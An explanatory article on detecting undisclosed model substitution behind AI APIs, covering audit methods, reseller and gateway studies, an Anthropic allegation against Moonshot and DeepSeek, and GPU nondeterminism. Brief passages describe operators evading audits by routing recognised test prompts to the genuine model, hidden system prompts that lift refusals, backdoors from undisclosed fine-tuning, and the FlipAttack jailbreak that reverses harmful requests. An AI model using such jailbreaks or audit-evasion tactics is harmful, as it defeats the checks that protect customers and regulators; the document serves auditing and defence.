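# Detecting undisclosed model substitution behind AI APIs and products

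## What model substitution is and what an auditor can observe

Most people who use a large language model send text over the internet to a company that runs the model and returns a reply. The request and the bill both name a model, but the customer never sees the machine that produced the reply. Model substitution happens when a different model, or an altered copy of the named one, replies and nobody tells the customer. The claimed model is the one the service names and bills for, and the substitute is the one that replies instead.

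An auditor, who may be a customer, a researcher or a public authority, tries to detect undisclosed model substitution from outside the service. How well they can do this depends heavily on what the service returns besides the text, and on whether they can get a trustworthy copy of the claimed model for comparison.

### The path of a request

A program that needs an answer from Llama, Meta's family of models, sends a prompt, the model's name and some settings through an API, the interface by which one program calls another. The request often goes first to a gateway, which passes requests to several companies' models through one interface. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes OpenRouter, a widely used one, as a gateway to more than 60 providers. Some customers instead use a reseller, an unofficial seller of access to a developer's models, which research papers also call a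 relay or a shadow API. The gateway or reseller forwards the request to a provider, the company whose servers run the model, and the answer returns by the same route. An endpoint is one model offered by one provider at one network address.

Substitution can happen at any of these stops. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a relay whose operator can rewrite the prompt and settings, send them to a different model, and edit the answer. A provider can load different weights under the same name, or use the right ones for only some requests. A gateway may also pass on a substitute unknowingly if the provider behind it switched the model. Answers usually include a field that gives a model's name, but the operator's software fills in that field, and nothing guarantees that it names the model that ran.

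### What comes back is a sample

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For each position in the answer, the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. The server draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats. The temperature setting controls how random the draw is. The server divides the model's raw scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities, so a low temperature concentrates the draw on the most likely tokens. At zero, the server takes the most likely token. A sampling seed is a number that fixes the random choices, so in principle the same request with the same seed gives the same text. Some APIs also return log probabilities, the natural logarithm of each token's probability. A token that is certain has a log probability of 0, one with an even chance has about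 −0.7, and less likely tokens have lower values.

Because answers are sampled randomly, two copies of the same model will often answer the same prompt in different words. One odd answer therefore doesn't prove substitution, and the auditor has to reason about the distribution that the answers come from.

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers set during training. Quantization stores them at lower precision, and the rounding slightly changes the model's output probabilities. For example, 70 billion parameters take up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each and 70 gigabytes at 8 bits. The developer of an open-weight model, such as Llama, has published its weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run it. The weights of closed models, such as GPT and Claude, stay with the developer and its cloud partners.

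### Kinds of substitution

The crudest substitute is a model from another family, such as a Mistral model in place of a Llama. A smaller model from the same family is less conspicuous. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an 8-billion-parameter model served in place of a 70-billion-parameter one. A provider can also serve an older release under the newer name, a quantized copy of the claimed model, or a copy fine-tuned (trained further) on other data. Undisclosed fine-tuning raises concerns beyond cost because it can introduce harmful behaviour or a backdoor, as Miao and colleagues point out. A hidden system prompt, a set of instructions that the operator places before the customer's text, does not change the weights but can change the answers a great deal. Some such prompts get a model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse.

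Any of these can affect every request or only some. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) uses "substitution" only when every request is affected and calls the partial kind "dilution"; other papers call it partial substitution or mixed routing. The operator may choose which requests to affect at random, or based on the prompt, the customer's service tier, the server load, or whether the request seems to be part of an audit.

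Providers often switch models openly, which is disclosed routing rather than substitution. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that requests for "gpt-5.6" go to a model named gpt-5.6-sol. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* describes a fallback that customers can opt into, in which Claude Opus 4.8 or Opus 5 can answer a request if Claude Fable 5.2's safety classifiers decline it.

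Faults are harder to classify. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) counts wrongly implemented sampling settings among the ways an API can distort a model's output, although the right weights are running in that case. A busy provider may also reroute requests to a less loaded variant without meaning to deceive. Cai and colleagues call this potentially benign in intent but still a breach of the implicit contract with the user. An outside test cannot determine intent, because a server misconfigured by accident and one set up to deceive can return the same text.

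Researchers also disagree about whether a lower-precision copy of a model counts as a substitute. Cai and colleagues treat an 8-bit copy as one. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, classes an endpoint as plainly honest if it advertises 8-bit weights or states no precision, and puts 4-bit endpoints in a separate category. It seems sensible to judge providers by what they promised, so a provider that advertises 8-bit weights and serves them has not substituted anything. If the provider promised nothing about precision, it is an open question whether a lower-precision copy is a substitute.

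### Motives, and who needs the answer

The most obvious motive for substitution is money. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, and half as much for Claude Opus 5.5. A reseller who billed customers for Fable 5.2 but forwarded their requests to Opus 5.5 would halve its own costs, assuming both models use the same number of tokens. Doing so for one request in ten would save 5%. A provider that runs open-weight models on its own machines would instead save memory and computing time, for instance by loading a 70-billion-parameter Llama when the customer ordered the 405-billion-parameter one. Both risk detection, but Miao and colleagues describe that risk as historically low.

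Customers want the model they paid for, and software built around one model may misbehave on another. Many researchers evaluate models through third-party APIs, as the HELM benchmark does, so a substitute's score can be published under the name of the model it replaced. Cai and colleagues warn that quantization and fine-tuning may also affect a model's safety. This concerns regulators, because safety tests of one model are weak evidence about a different model served to the public. When Gao and colleagues wrote, neither users nor regulators had a rigorous way to check for substitution themselves.

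### The problem stated formally

Cai and colleagues put the question as a choice between two hypotheses. Let x be a prompt from π, the distribution of prompts that interest the auditor, and let y be an answer. P_spec(y|x) is the probability that the claimed (or "specified") model gives answer y to prompt x. P_actual(y|x) is the probability that the endpoint does. Then:

H₀ (honest provider): P_actual(y|x) = P_spec(y|x) for all x from π

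H₁ (substitution): P_actual(y|x) ≠ P_spec(y|x) for some x from π

The auditor collects answers from the endpoint, and usually reference answers too, then assesses whether the two sets could plausibly come from the same distribution.

Substitution can also be partial. If the endpoint sends a random share ρ of requests to a substitute with distribution P_alt, then P_actual = (1 − ρ)P_spec + ρP_alt. The auditor therefore has to detect a difference of P_actual − P_spec = ρ(P_alt − P_spec). If one request in ten is replaced, this is a tenth of the difference under full substitution.

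An auditor can't verify that H₀ holds for all x, because an audit uses a limited set of prompts. Cai and colleagues describe a provider that recognises well-known benchmark questions and routes them to the genuine model. If the auditor sends only such questions, H₀ holds for every prompt in the audit even though it fails for customers' prompts.

The label on H₁ is also too strong, because an undocumented temperature setting makes the two distributions unequal even when the claimed model is running. Miao and colleagues concede that their test alone cannot tell a substitute from an added retrieval step, a tool or some other change in how the relay serves the model. *CertClaim* (2026) raises a similar objection to methods that represent the claimed model in only one configuration. Such methods can wrongly reject an authorised variant because it most resembles another model, or wrongly accept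 a model derived from the claimed one because it most resembles the claimed one.

*API-TAIL* therefore tests the composite null hypothesis that the claimed model would produce these answers under some configuration c in a set C of legitimate configurations. Choosing C means returning to the dispute over what counts as honest. A wider set protects more honest providers from accusation but can let more substitutes go undetected.

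A test's false-positive rate is how often it flags an honest provider, and its power is how often it flags a provider that substitutes models. Both are needed to judge a test, since a test that never flags anyone has a perfect false-positive rate but no power. Suppose 10 of 100 endpoints substitute models, and a test has a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power. On average, it will flag 8 of the 10 substituting endpoints and 4.5 of the 90 honest ones, so more than a third of its flags will be wrong. False positives also accumulate with repeated testing, so a weekly audit with the same 5% rate would flag an honest provider two or three times a year.

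A given test's power also varies with the substitute, the share of requests replaced and the number of requests the auditor sends. In one set of 200-request audits of the model Qwen3.8-27B, with short answers and one request in ten replaced, *API-TAIL* had a power of 0.33 against a copy of the previous release and 1.00 against a DeepSeek model.

### Levels of access

Users of a chat product can observe the least. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that users and outside auditors of commercial services typically see a fixed interface, cannot control sampling, and cannot see internal logs. An API at least lets the auditor choose the prompts and repeat them. With the returned text alone, the auditor can compare many answers with many reference answers. An auditor who also has the claimed model's weights can compute how likely that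 model would be to produce each returned answer.

Log probabilities show all or part of the distribution from which a model's text is sampled. Cai and colleagues rate them the strongest signal available without special hardware, although the same model's values vary slightly between software and hardware set-ups. With a controllable seed and the weights, an auditor could recompute an answer and compare it token by token, but numerical noise can prevent an exact match. Across 100 prompts with random sampling switched off, Cai and colleagues never got an exact match between API services and their own copies of Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. A provider can also supply proof of what it runs, either cryptographically or through attestation, which is a statement signed by a hardware key about the software and data loaded on a machine. Both methods require the provider's cooperation, and attestation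 shifts trust to the hardware maker.

The developers of the leading closed models have been restricting the middle levels of access. According to a table that Cai and colleagues compiled in March 2025, OpenAI and DeepSeek returned log probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens at each position, Google's Vertex AI returned them for five, and Anthropic returned none. OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion* still lists up to 20. But OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the log-probability and temperature settings unless reasoning effort is set to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer that option, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't.

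Gemini 2.5 Flash returned log probabilities. When J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum whether their absence from newer models was a bug (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*), the reply was that the 3.X models no longer return them and that this is intended. Users in another thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, reported that the feature had stopped working overnight. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, its OpenAI-compatible interface still ignores requests for log probabilities and for a seed, and Claude models from version 4.7 on reject any temperature below 1.

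OpenAI now marks the seed parameter as deprecated and never guaranteed that it would produce identical output. An API can also ignore a setting without returning an error. According to DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*, the API accepts a temperature in thinking mode but does not apply it, so an auditor who believes the comparison runs at temperature zero may be wrong.

Companies that host other developers' models often provide more log probability data. DeepInfra's *Log Probabilities* documents up to 20 alternatives per token, and *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* found that 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter returned log probabilities of some kind.

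For an open-weight model, the auditor can also download the weights to get a reference model, which is a trusted copy of the claimed model. Some models are too large for most people to run themselves. The 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, for example, needs about 810 gigabytes at 16 bits, so most people can use it only through somebody else's API. For a closed model, the best reference is the developer's own endpoint, which Miao and colleagues assume serves the claimed model. An auditor can use that endpoint to check a reseller, but a customer who suspects the developer can only compare it with answers saved from it earlier, as Gao and colleagues suggest. This comparison can reveal that something changed, but not whether the endpoint served the right model originally.

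## Where mismatches between claimed and served models have been found

Auditors have found signs of substitution at unofficial resellers and commercial gateways, and one AI developer has accused two others of it. The audits inferred substitution by comparing answers, while the accusation rests on records that only the accuser holds. Most of the measurements show that an endpoint did not behave like the claimed model, but they rarely establish whether the cause was a different model, a changed setting or a fault.

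### Resellers used in research

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not sell access to their models in every country, and many researchers in the excluded places use resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for these resellers in code published with research papers. They began with 2,113 papers with public code from two 2024 conferences, ICLR and ACL. Among these they identified 92 projects that called a language model's API, 21 of which called at least one reseller. They then searched GitHub for other projects that used the same resellers' addresses, and repeated the search until they found no new resellers.

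The researchers identified 17 resellers, not counting gateways such as OpenRouter that disclose where they send requests. The resellers' addresses appeared in the code of 187 papers, 116 of which had been accepted at peer-reviewed venues. Fifteen of the 17 services were run by individuals who gave no clear information about their identity, and four of the 17 had shut down by the time the researchers wrote up their results.

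Zhang and colleagues tested three of the more popular services, which they call A, E and H, between September and December 2025. They bought access to the same eight models from each service, giving 24 endpoints. Their main tool was LLMmap, which sends a fixed set of questions and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. Eleven of the 24 endpoints (45.83%) matched a model other than the one advertised. Another three matched the advertised model, but their answers differed noticeably more from that model's usual answers than the official API's did.

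The 11 mismatches are of several kinds:

| Advertised model | Closest match | Service | What the match would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | A, E | Small open-weight model from another developer |
| GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | H | Small open-weight model from another developer |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Gemma-2-9B | H | Small open-weight model from another developer |
| DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | A | Older release |
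| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | A, H | Same model with "thinking" switched off |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | Gemini-2.5-flash | A, E | Newer, more expensive model |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | A | Larger model from the same family |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 | H | Larger, more expensive model |

Only the first five rows look like a seller cutting costs, and one of those is a changed setting rather than a different model. At the time, DeepSeek-Reasoner and DeepSeek-Chat were the same V3.2 model, with long reasoning before the answer turned on for Reasoner and off for Chat. Customers who paid for the reasoning still got worse results, with service A's DeepSeek-Reasoner scoring 38.89 percentage points below the official one on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems.

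The last three rows are harder to explain. GPT-5 costs five times as much as GPT-5-mini at OpenAI's prices, so a reseller who paid those prices would lose money by serving GPT-5 to customers who had ordered GPT-5-mini. Perhaps service H paid for its access in some other way, or perhaps LLMmap confused the two related models. Service A's prices are even odder, because it charged about seven times Google's price for Gemini-2.0-flash, returned answers that matched Gemini-2.5-flash, and charged less for Gemini-2.5-flash when customers ordered it by name.

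The GPT-5 result is a good reason not to treat a match as proof of which model was served. The supposed GPT-5 at services A and E matched GLM-4-9B, which has only 9 billion parameters, yet it scored only 2.22 to 7.78 points below the real GPT-5 on AIME. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this gap is much smaller than the difference between the two models would predict. They suggest that a substitute can keep up with the claimed model on standard tasks and fall behind on harder ones, but AIME is one of the harder ones. When they ran Qwen2.5-7B themselves, it solved 3.33% of the AIME problems, compared with 14.44% for GPT-4o-mini, a far weaker model than GPT-5.

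It seems more likely that endpoints A and E were serving some other strong model, or GPT-5 itself with an altered prompt. LLMmap can only return one of the 60 models in its database, and GLM-4-9B may have been the nearest match. But a second method, a statistical test of whether two sets of answers come from the same distribution, also distinguished both endpoints from the official GPT-5. Across all the endpoints and benchmarks the researchers tried, this test found a difference in 40 of 66 comparisons.

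### How far to trust the reseller results

Zhang and colleagues built six endpoints to test how often their methods go wrong. Three served the advertised model, and the other three served substitutes based on the audit's findings: GLM-4-9B advertised as GPT-5, Gemini-2.5-flash as Gemini-2.0-flash, and DeepSeek-Chat as DeepSeek-Reasoner.

| Method | Honest endpoint flagged | Substitute missed |
|---|---|---|
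| LLMmap | 3% | 5% |
| Equality test | 4.67% | 18.67% |

With a 3% false-positive rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce less than one mismatch on average, so chance is unlikely to explain 11. But none of the honest endpoints used to estimate this rate served the right model with changed settings or behind a hidden system prompt, as a real reseller might. The 3% is therefore weak evidence of how often LLMmap would name the wrong model in those conditions.

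Zhang and colleagues write that a match "supports but does not prove" which model is running, and that their term "deceptive model claim" does not establish what the operator intended. Passing both tests doesn't prove honesty either, since a close enough imitation could also pass, and a reseller can switch models after an audit.

Five of service A's eight endpoints matched the wrong model, compared with four at service H and two of eight at service E. Service E draws on more than 54 upstream suppliers and labels some of its endpoints as reverse-engineered, distilled or degraded in capability. Selling those endpoints is closer to disclosed routing than to substitution, because the customer has been warned. However, the researchers bought only endpoints that E labelled as official, so those warnings did not cover the two mismatches.

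### The same drop at three sellers

The audit found the largest difference between the official API and resellers for Gemini-2.5-flash, even though LLMmap, the identity check, matched the model correctly at all three resellers. On MedQA, a set of questions from the US medical licensing exam, the official API scored 83.82% and each reseller scored about 37%. On a legal reasoning test, the resellers scored 40 to 43 points lower than the official API.

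The three resellers' results were almost identical. Out of 1,273 medical questions, the official API was right and the reseller wrong on 619 at service A, 617 at E and 621 at H. A shared cause is much more plausible than three sellers each choosing their own cheap substitute and getting such similar scores, but Zhang and colleagues say that performance results alone cannot establish what the cause was.

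They conjecture that the resellers served the real model with its thinking disabled or sharply reduced, which would save money and might leave the fingerprint intact. But other results in the same audit are hard to reconcile with this explanation. DeepSeek-Chat, which answers without thinking, scored 73% on the same medical questions, so a capable model can score well above 37% without thinking. Reduced thinking should hurt performance on AIME the most, but the equality test found no difference there between the official Gemini-2.5-flash and any of the three resellers' versions. The length of the AIME responses also varied by thousands of tokens at all three resellers, which would be surprising if thinking were switched off.

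A shared supplier would explain the similarity better. Resellers often buy from other resellers, and a single wholesaler that cut prompts short or inserted instructions would affect everyone downstream. Shared software is a weaker explanation because, although Service E runs on New API, an open-source package for reselling model access, A and H use no such package.

The audit itself could also have caused the drop. The researchers sent some requests to Google and others to resellers, and a difference in how the two routes handled Gemini's settings or answer format could have lowered all three resellers' scores equally. That difference would have to be specific to Gemini, because the resellers' GPT-5-mini agreed with the official version on 92% to 95% of the medical questions. Running the same questions through Google's API with thinking switched off would test whether that setting explains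 the drop. For now, the drop is best described as the result of a changed setting or an unexplained fault, and it is weak evidence that the resellers served a different model.

The cause may not matter much to people who relied on these endpoints. A medical study that used them would have reported less than half of Gemini's real score. Zhang and colleagues also tested the models with FlipAttack, which reverses the text of harmful requests to get a model to answer them, and scored the harmfulness of the answers. On one set of requests, the official Gemini-2.5-flash scored 0.90 and the resellers' versions scored 0.67 to 0.68, so a safety paper based on the resellers would have made Gemini look safer than it was. Under a different attack, GPT-5-mini at service A looked less safe than the official model, with a score of 0.04 against 0.02.

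### Gateways

Gateways are more mainstream than these resellers. In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested ten commercial gateways, which they do not name, with a tool called GateScope.

GateScope has 55 probes: 15 competition mathematics problems, 10 graduate-level science questions, 15 questions about events between 2021 and 2025, and 15 multi-step geography puzzles. One puzzle is to name the highest geographic feature associated with the area where Starbucks began. A model has to connect Starbucks to Seattle, Seattle to Washington, and Washington to its highest point, Mount Rainier.

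Each prompt specifies a fixed reply format, a list of reasoning steps followed by a final answer. This removes much of the random variation in wording and makes the replies easy to measure. For each reply, GateScope records whether the answer is right, the number of steps, their length and how much it varies, whether the reply uses mathematical typesetting, and whether it follows the format. Lin and colleagues did not ask the models to name themselves, because an operator can change that answer with a system prompt.

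The researchers collected 660 replies from each of 24 models through the developers' own APIs. For each model, they trained a separate classifier to distinguish its replies from the other models', using a method that combines many small decision trees. On replies held back from training, the classifiers had an average F1 score of 0.968. F1 accounts for both missed and false identifications, and a perfect score is 1. The researchers also tested five models that no classifier had been trained on, and the classifiers did not identify any of them as a known model.

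At each gateway, Lin and colleagues collected 275 replies per model and counted how many the classifier recognised as the claimed model. The classifier recognised 97.09% of replies from OpenAI's own API as GPT-5. The share was the same at one gateway, between 89% and 95% at four others, 71% at another, and 48.00%, 34.91% and 13.09% at three more. The tenth gateway did not offer GPT-5.

The share of requests that reached GPT-5 at the worst gateway could be higher or lower than 13%, because the classifier relies on features of the replies such as their length and number of steps. Genuine GPT-5 replies could fail if the gateway had lowered the model's reasoning effort or added a prompt, and some of a substitute's replies could pass.

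The worst gateway did badly on everything it sold, with between 38% and 63% of replies recognised for every model other than GPT-5. That includes GPT-5-nano and GPT-4.1-nano, which are so cheap that there is little to gain by replacing them. The gateway therefore seems to have done something to all its traffic, possibly on top of replacing GPT-5. The gateway with 34.91% for GPT-5 also had a low share for o3, another OpenAI reasoning model, at 39%, but its other models were all between 78% and 90%. Substitution of GPT-5 and o3 is a more plausible explanation in that case.

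Lin and colleagues reviewed the gateways' documentation, price lists and policies and found no explicit disclosure of such practices. They say only that the gateways "may" have routed prompts to other models, and they describe the results as a snapshot. That caution seems right, since GateScope cannot observe a gateway's routing.

#### Long conversations and bills

A gateway can also serve the right model but withhold part of the conversation. Models do not remember earlier turns, so the customer's software sends the whole history each time, and an operator can save money by silently dropping some of it. Lin and colleagues tested for this with a 25-turn conversation. They give the model an identity and a favourite toy, change the toy from LEGO to Transformers after ten turns, and fill the rest with unrelated talk. In the last two turns, they ask for the identity and the toy.

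The official GPT-4o answered correctly at both final checks in all five runs. At one gateway, the supposed GPT-4o passed the first check once and the second twice. That gateway also returned four different values of the system fingerprint, an identifier that usually changes when the model or its set-up does, while the official API returned one. A model switch or a shortened history would fit these results. Forgetting alone is not a reliable sign of substitution, because the official GPT-4o-mini passed the first check only once and the second only twice in five runs. A customer with no official baseline could therefore easily accuse an honest gateway.

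For billing, Lin and colleagues worked out what each conversation should have cost under the gateway's own published prices:

expected cost = (input tokens − cached tokens) × input price + cached tokens × cached price + output tokens × output price

Cached tokens are parts of the prompt that the server has already processed and often charges less for. For GPT-4o, eight of the ten gateways billed exactly the expected amount. One charged 7.6% too much, and another charged $11.09 instead of the $6.81 calculated from its own prices and token counts, an excess of 62.8%.

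Overcharging was not a reliable sign of substitution. For the gateway with the 62.8% excess, 90% of GPT-4o replies were recognised as GPT-4o, while the gateway with the worst identity results billed correctly. Correct billing could still be expensive, as one gateway that billed exactly as advertised charged $10.14 for work that cost $2.27 at OpenAI.

### How resale at a discount can pay

Some resellers charge far less than the official price. Substitution would explain this, but so would obtaining access to the genuine model cheaply or illegally.

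*Free tokens for sale*, by the identity-management software company Okta, describes a service called Poison Claude. The service's website says it pools accounts with free credit, such as a $100 bonus for Amazon's Bedrock platform, and charges 5% to 15% of the official price per token. At those rates, the seller earns $5 to $15 from $100 of credit, so it profits only if each account costs less than that to obtain. A seller's advertising is poor evidence of what it does, but the business described is at least plausible.

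Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives firmer evidence of this supply, based on accounts that the company says it investigated and banned. According to the report, proxy services open thousands of accounts with false identities, stolen or fake payment cards and stolen API keys, and sell the access in places where Anthropic does not offer its models. In one case, an account that appeared to belong to one user was a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days.

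Anthropic says that some of these services also make money by saving customers' conversations, often without the customers' knowledge, and selling them to companies that train their own models on Claude's answers. It says SenseTime used transcripts bought this way. It also says that another Chinese developer, MiniMax, set up a proxy service through a shell company, apparently to collect conversations. That service offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

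A reseller in this trade has a good reason to serve the real Claude, because transcripts from a cheap substitute would be worth much less to its buyers. A very low price is therefore weak evidence of substitution, although it may indicate stolen access or a seller who keeps the customer's data. This cheap supply is also unreliable, because when a developer bans the accounts, the reseller has to find new ones, stop serving, or send the requests to another model.

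A high price doesn't guarantee the claimed model either. Service A charged the full official price for the GPT-5 endpoint that failed both identity tests, and service H charged 9% more than OpenAI for the endpoint sold as GPT-4o-mini that matched Qwen2.5-7B. Across 24 endpoints, Zhang and colleagues found no relationship between a reseller's price relative to the official one and how far its accuracy fell, though with so few endpoints they could have missed a modest one.

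### The allegation against Moonshot and DeepSeek

On September 10, 2026, Anthropic accused two Chinese developers of substituting models on their own services, unlike the cases above, in which a middleman stood between the customer and the developer. Anthropic says that Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, silently forwarded customers' requests to Claude and displayed Claude's answers as Kimi's. It says Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts in one ten-day period, the vast majority of them to Claude Opus. Anthropic also says that Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges and used them to train its models.

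Anthropic accuses DeepSeek of a more selective practice. DeepSeek allegedly searched incoming requests for text that revealed which coding tool the customer was using, such as Claude Code or OpenCode, then tagged those customers and relayed requests from some of them to Claude Opus. Anthropic does not say how many requests DeepSeek forwarded this way. It reports over 12.1 million exchanges with DeepSeek in 14 days of July, but that figure covers the whole effort to collect training data, and most of those exchanges may not have involved a customer request.

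If these accounts are true, both are clear cases of substitution by another company's model. Customers may even have received better answers than they paid for, but Anthropic stresses the harm to their privacy. It says the forwarded material included internal code and working login credentials from several large Chinese companies, entered by an engineer who believed that only Kimi was processing them. Anthropic says it does not know whether Moonshot told its customers about the forwarding, and that DeepSeek's customers were likely unaware of it.

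Anthropic is in a better position than an outside auditor in one respect, because it received the requests. But it has not published the records that link the accounts to Moonshot and DeepSeek, or shown how it knows that customers were given Claude's answers. It also competes with both companies. In an earlier statement, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, it had already accused Moonshot of obtaining more than 3.4 million exchanges through hundreds of fraudulent accounts. The claim about forwarding customers' requests remains a detailed allegation by one interested party.

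Neither company has offered a rebuttal in the coverage that followed. 林's *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (2026) reports that Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg and that DeepSeek did not answer a request sent outside office hours. Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called American accusations of large-scale distillation (training one model on another's output) baseless. The ministry was responding to US officials, and 林 dates its statement to before Anthropic's report, so it was not a response to the claim about customers' requests.

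It is also unclear what share of Kimi's traffic the three hundred thousand requests in ten days represented. It could be small, and 林 points out that this share determines how far the service depended on Claude. A person who tried Kimi during those days may have received Claude's answers often, rarely or never.

Anthropic's accusation against Xiaomi is different. It says Xiaomi replayed its customers' conversations to Claude afterwards to produce training data, but it found no indication that Xiaomi used Claude's answers to serve those customers. If this is right, Xiaomi misused its customers' data but still gave them answers from the model they had chosen, so no test of those answers could have revealed the misuse.

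If a developer is substituting models, as alleged here, auditors cannot use its own endpoint as the reference. Moonshot and DeepSeek have published the weights of many of their models, so auditors can run reference copies of those. If DeepSeek chose which requests to substitute based on the coding tool that sent them, an auditor who sent plain test questions would have reached the real DeepSeek model every time. To detect the substitution, the auditor would have to send test requests through the same tools that customers use.

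### Faults and disclosed fallbacks

A developer's service can also depart from its normal behaviour by accident. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that a routing error had sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for longer inputs, and that a separate bug had corrupted some answers. Customers had noticed worse answers before the company explained them.

Faults like these are a reason for caution about the gateway and reseller results. Zhang and colleagues note that an endpoint can serve the right model and still give poor answers because of misconfigured settings, shortened prompts or hidden changes to the customer's text. Developers sometimes investigate such problems and publish the cause. The researchers did not contact the three resellers, fearing they would change their endpoints during the study, so the resellers had no chance to do the same.

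The opt-in fallback from Claude Fable 5.2 to a weaker Opus model is a planned change. A test based only on the text could flag the Opus answers as substitution, because a different model did write them. These answers will be most common on prompts about sensitive subjects, which are the most likely to trigger Fable's safety classifiers. An auditor who uses such prompts should check whether the fallback is on before treating an Opus-like answer as a sign of deception.

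## Why an honest provider's answers vary

The same model often gives different texts for the same prompt, even at temperature zero (also called greedy decoding), which should make its output repeatable. The simplest audit, which runs a prompt on both the endpoint and a reference copy and checks whether the two texts are identical, can therefore fail an honest provider. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which Horace He and the company Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt 1,000 times through a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with greedy decoding and got 80 different texts.

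An audit has to allow for this variation. Some of it is numerical noise, which arises even when every setting is the same. The rest comes from settings that providers choose and often don't document.

### How rounding makes the order of addition matter

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round the result of each addition. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only 7 bits for the fraction, as Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, explain. With an implied leading 1, that makes 8 significant binary digits. Between 256 and 512, this is only enough to represent the even numbers. The number 257 lies exactly halfway between 256 and 258, and the standard rounding rule turns it into 256. So:

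(256 + 1) + 1 = 256 + 1 = 256

256 + (1 + 1) = 256 + 2 = 258

Yuan and colleagues give an example with smaller numbers. In bfloat16, adding 0.0016 and 0.0027 first and then 1.0 gives about 1.008, while adding 1.0 to either small number first gives a total of exactly 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, the order doesn't affect the result for these three numbers, but it can still change other sums.

A language model computes most of its internal values by adding up thousands of products. To do this quickly, a GPU splits each sum into pieces, adds up the pieces in parallel and combines the subtotals. The kernel, the small GPU program that carries out the operation, determines the number of pieces and therefore the order of addition.

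### What changes the order

Providers process many customers' requests together in a batch because this uses the GPU more efficiently. The fastest way to split a sum depends on the batch size, so the software changes its kernels or their settings as the batch size changes. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath et al., 2026) describes one common method, split-K, which divides a long sum among several groups of processors and is especially useful for small batches. A customer's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service. Horace He, quoted by Willison (2025), calls this varying load the primary reason that nearly all endpoints are nondeterministic.

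*Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of load alone. Two models answered the 1,319 school mathematics problems in the GSM8K benchmark at three levels of load, using the same GPUs and the same inference engine (the software that runs a model for many users). The text changed on 790 problems (60%) for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 484 (37%) for Llama-3.1-70B. The final answer changed on only 33 and 16 problems respectively, and each model's accuracy moved by about 0.3 percentage points. A check for identical text would therefore often have failed even though the model was the same and its accuracy had barely changed.

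Reusing earlier results has a similar effect. If a server has already processed the start of a conversation, it can reuse those results and process only the new part. This groups the additions differently from processing the whole conversation at once.

The type of GPU matters even more. Nvidia's software selects different kernels for different GPUs, and the GPUs' tensor cores, which do most of the multiplication, round intermediate results in undocumented ways that vary between generations. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues ran three models on three types of GPU with otherwise identical software (*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, 2026). Depending on the model and benchmark, greedy decoding produced different text on at least two of the GPUs for 31% to 100% of problems, with a median of about 85%.

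Large models don't fit on one GPU, so providers spread them over several. Each GPU computes part of a sum and the parts are then combined, so the order of addition also depends on the number of GPUs. Yuan and colleagues tested 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. The accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12. The test has only 30 problems, so this is equivalent to fewer than three problems. Answer length also varied, with an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens per problem.

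Mixture-of-experts models, such as Qwen3-30B-A3B, depend on the batch in another way. For each token, they use only a few of their many sub-networks, called experts. Karvonen and colleagues note that limits on an expert's capacity can make the choice of experts depend on which other requests are in the batch. The model then does a different calculation, rather than the same one in a different order.

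### From a rounding error to a different text

Most rounding errors don't change the text, because one token is usually much more probable than the others. They can change it when two tokens are nearly tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one set-up. In another, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so it wrote "have" instead.

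Cooper and colleagues worked out how often this should happen. Let g be the margin, the difference between the log probabilities of the two most likely tokens, and let Δ be the change in that margin from one GPU to another. The token flips if the change is larger than the margin and goes in the right direction, which it does about half the time. The chance of a flip at one position, p, and the chance that an answer of L tokens diverges somewhere are then:

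p = ½ · E[P(g < |Δ|)]

P(answer diverges) = 1 − (1 − p)^L

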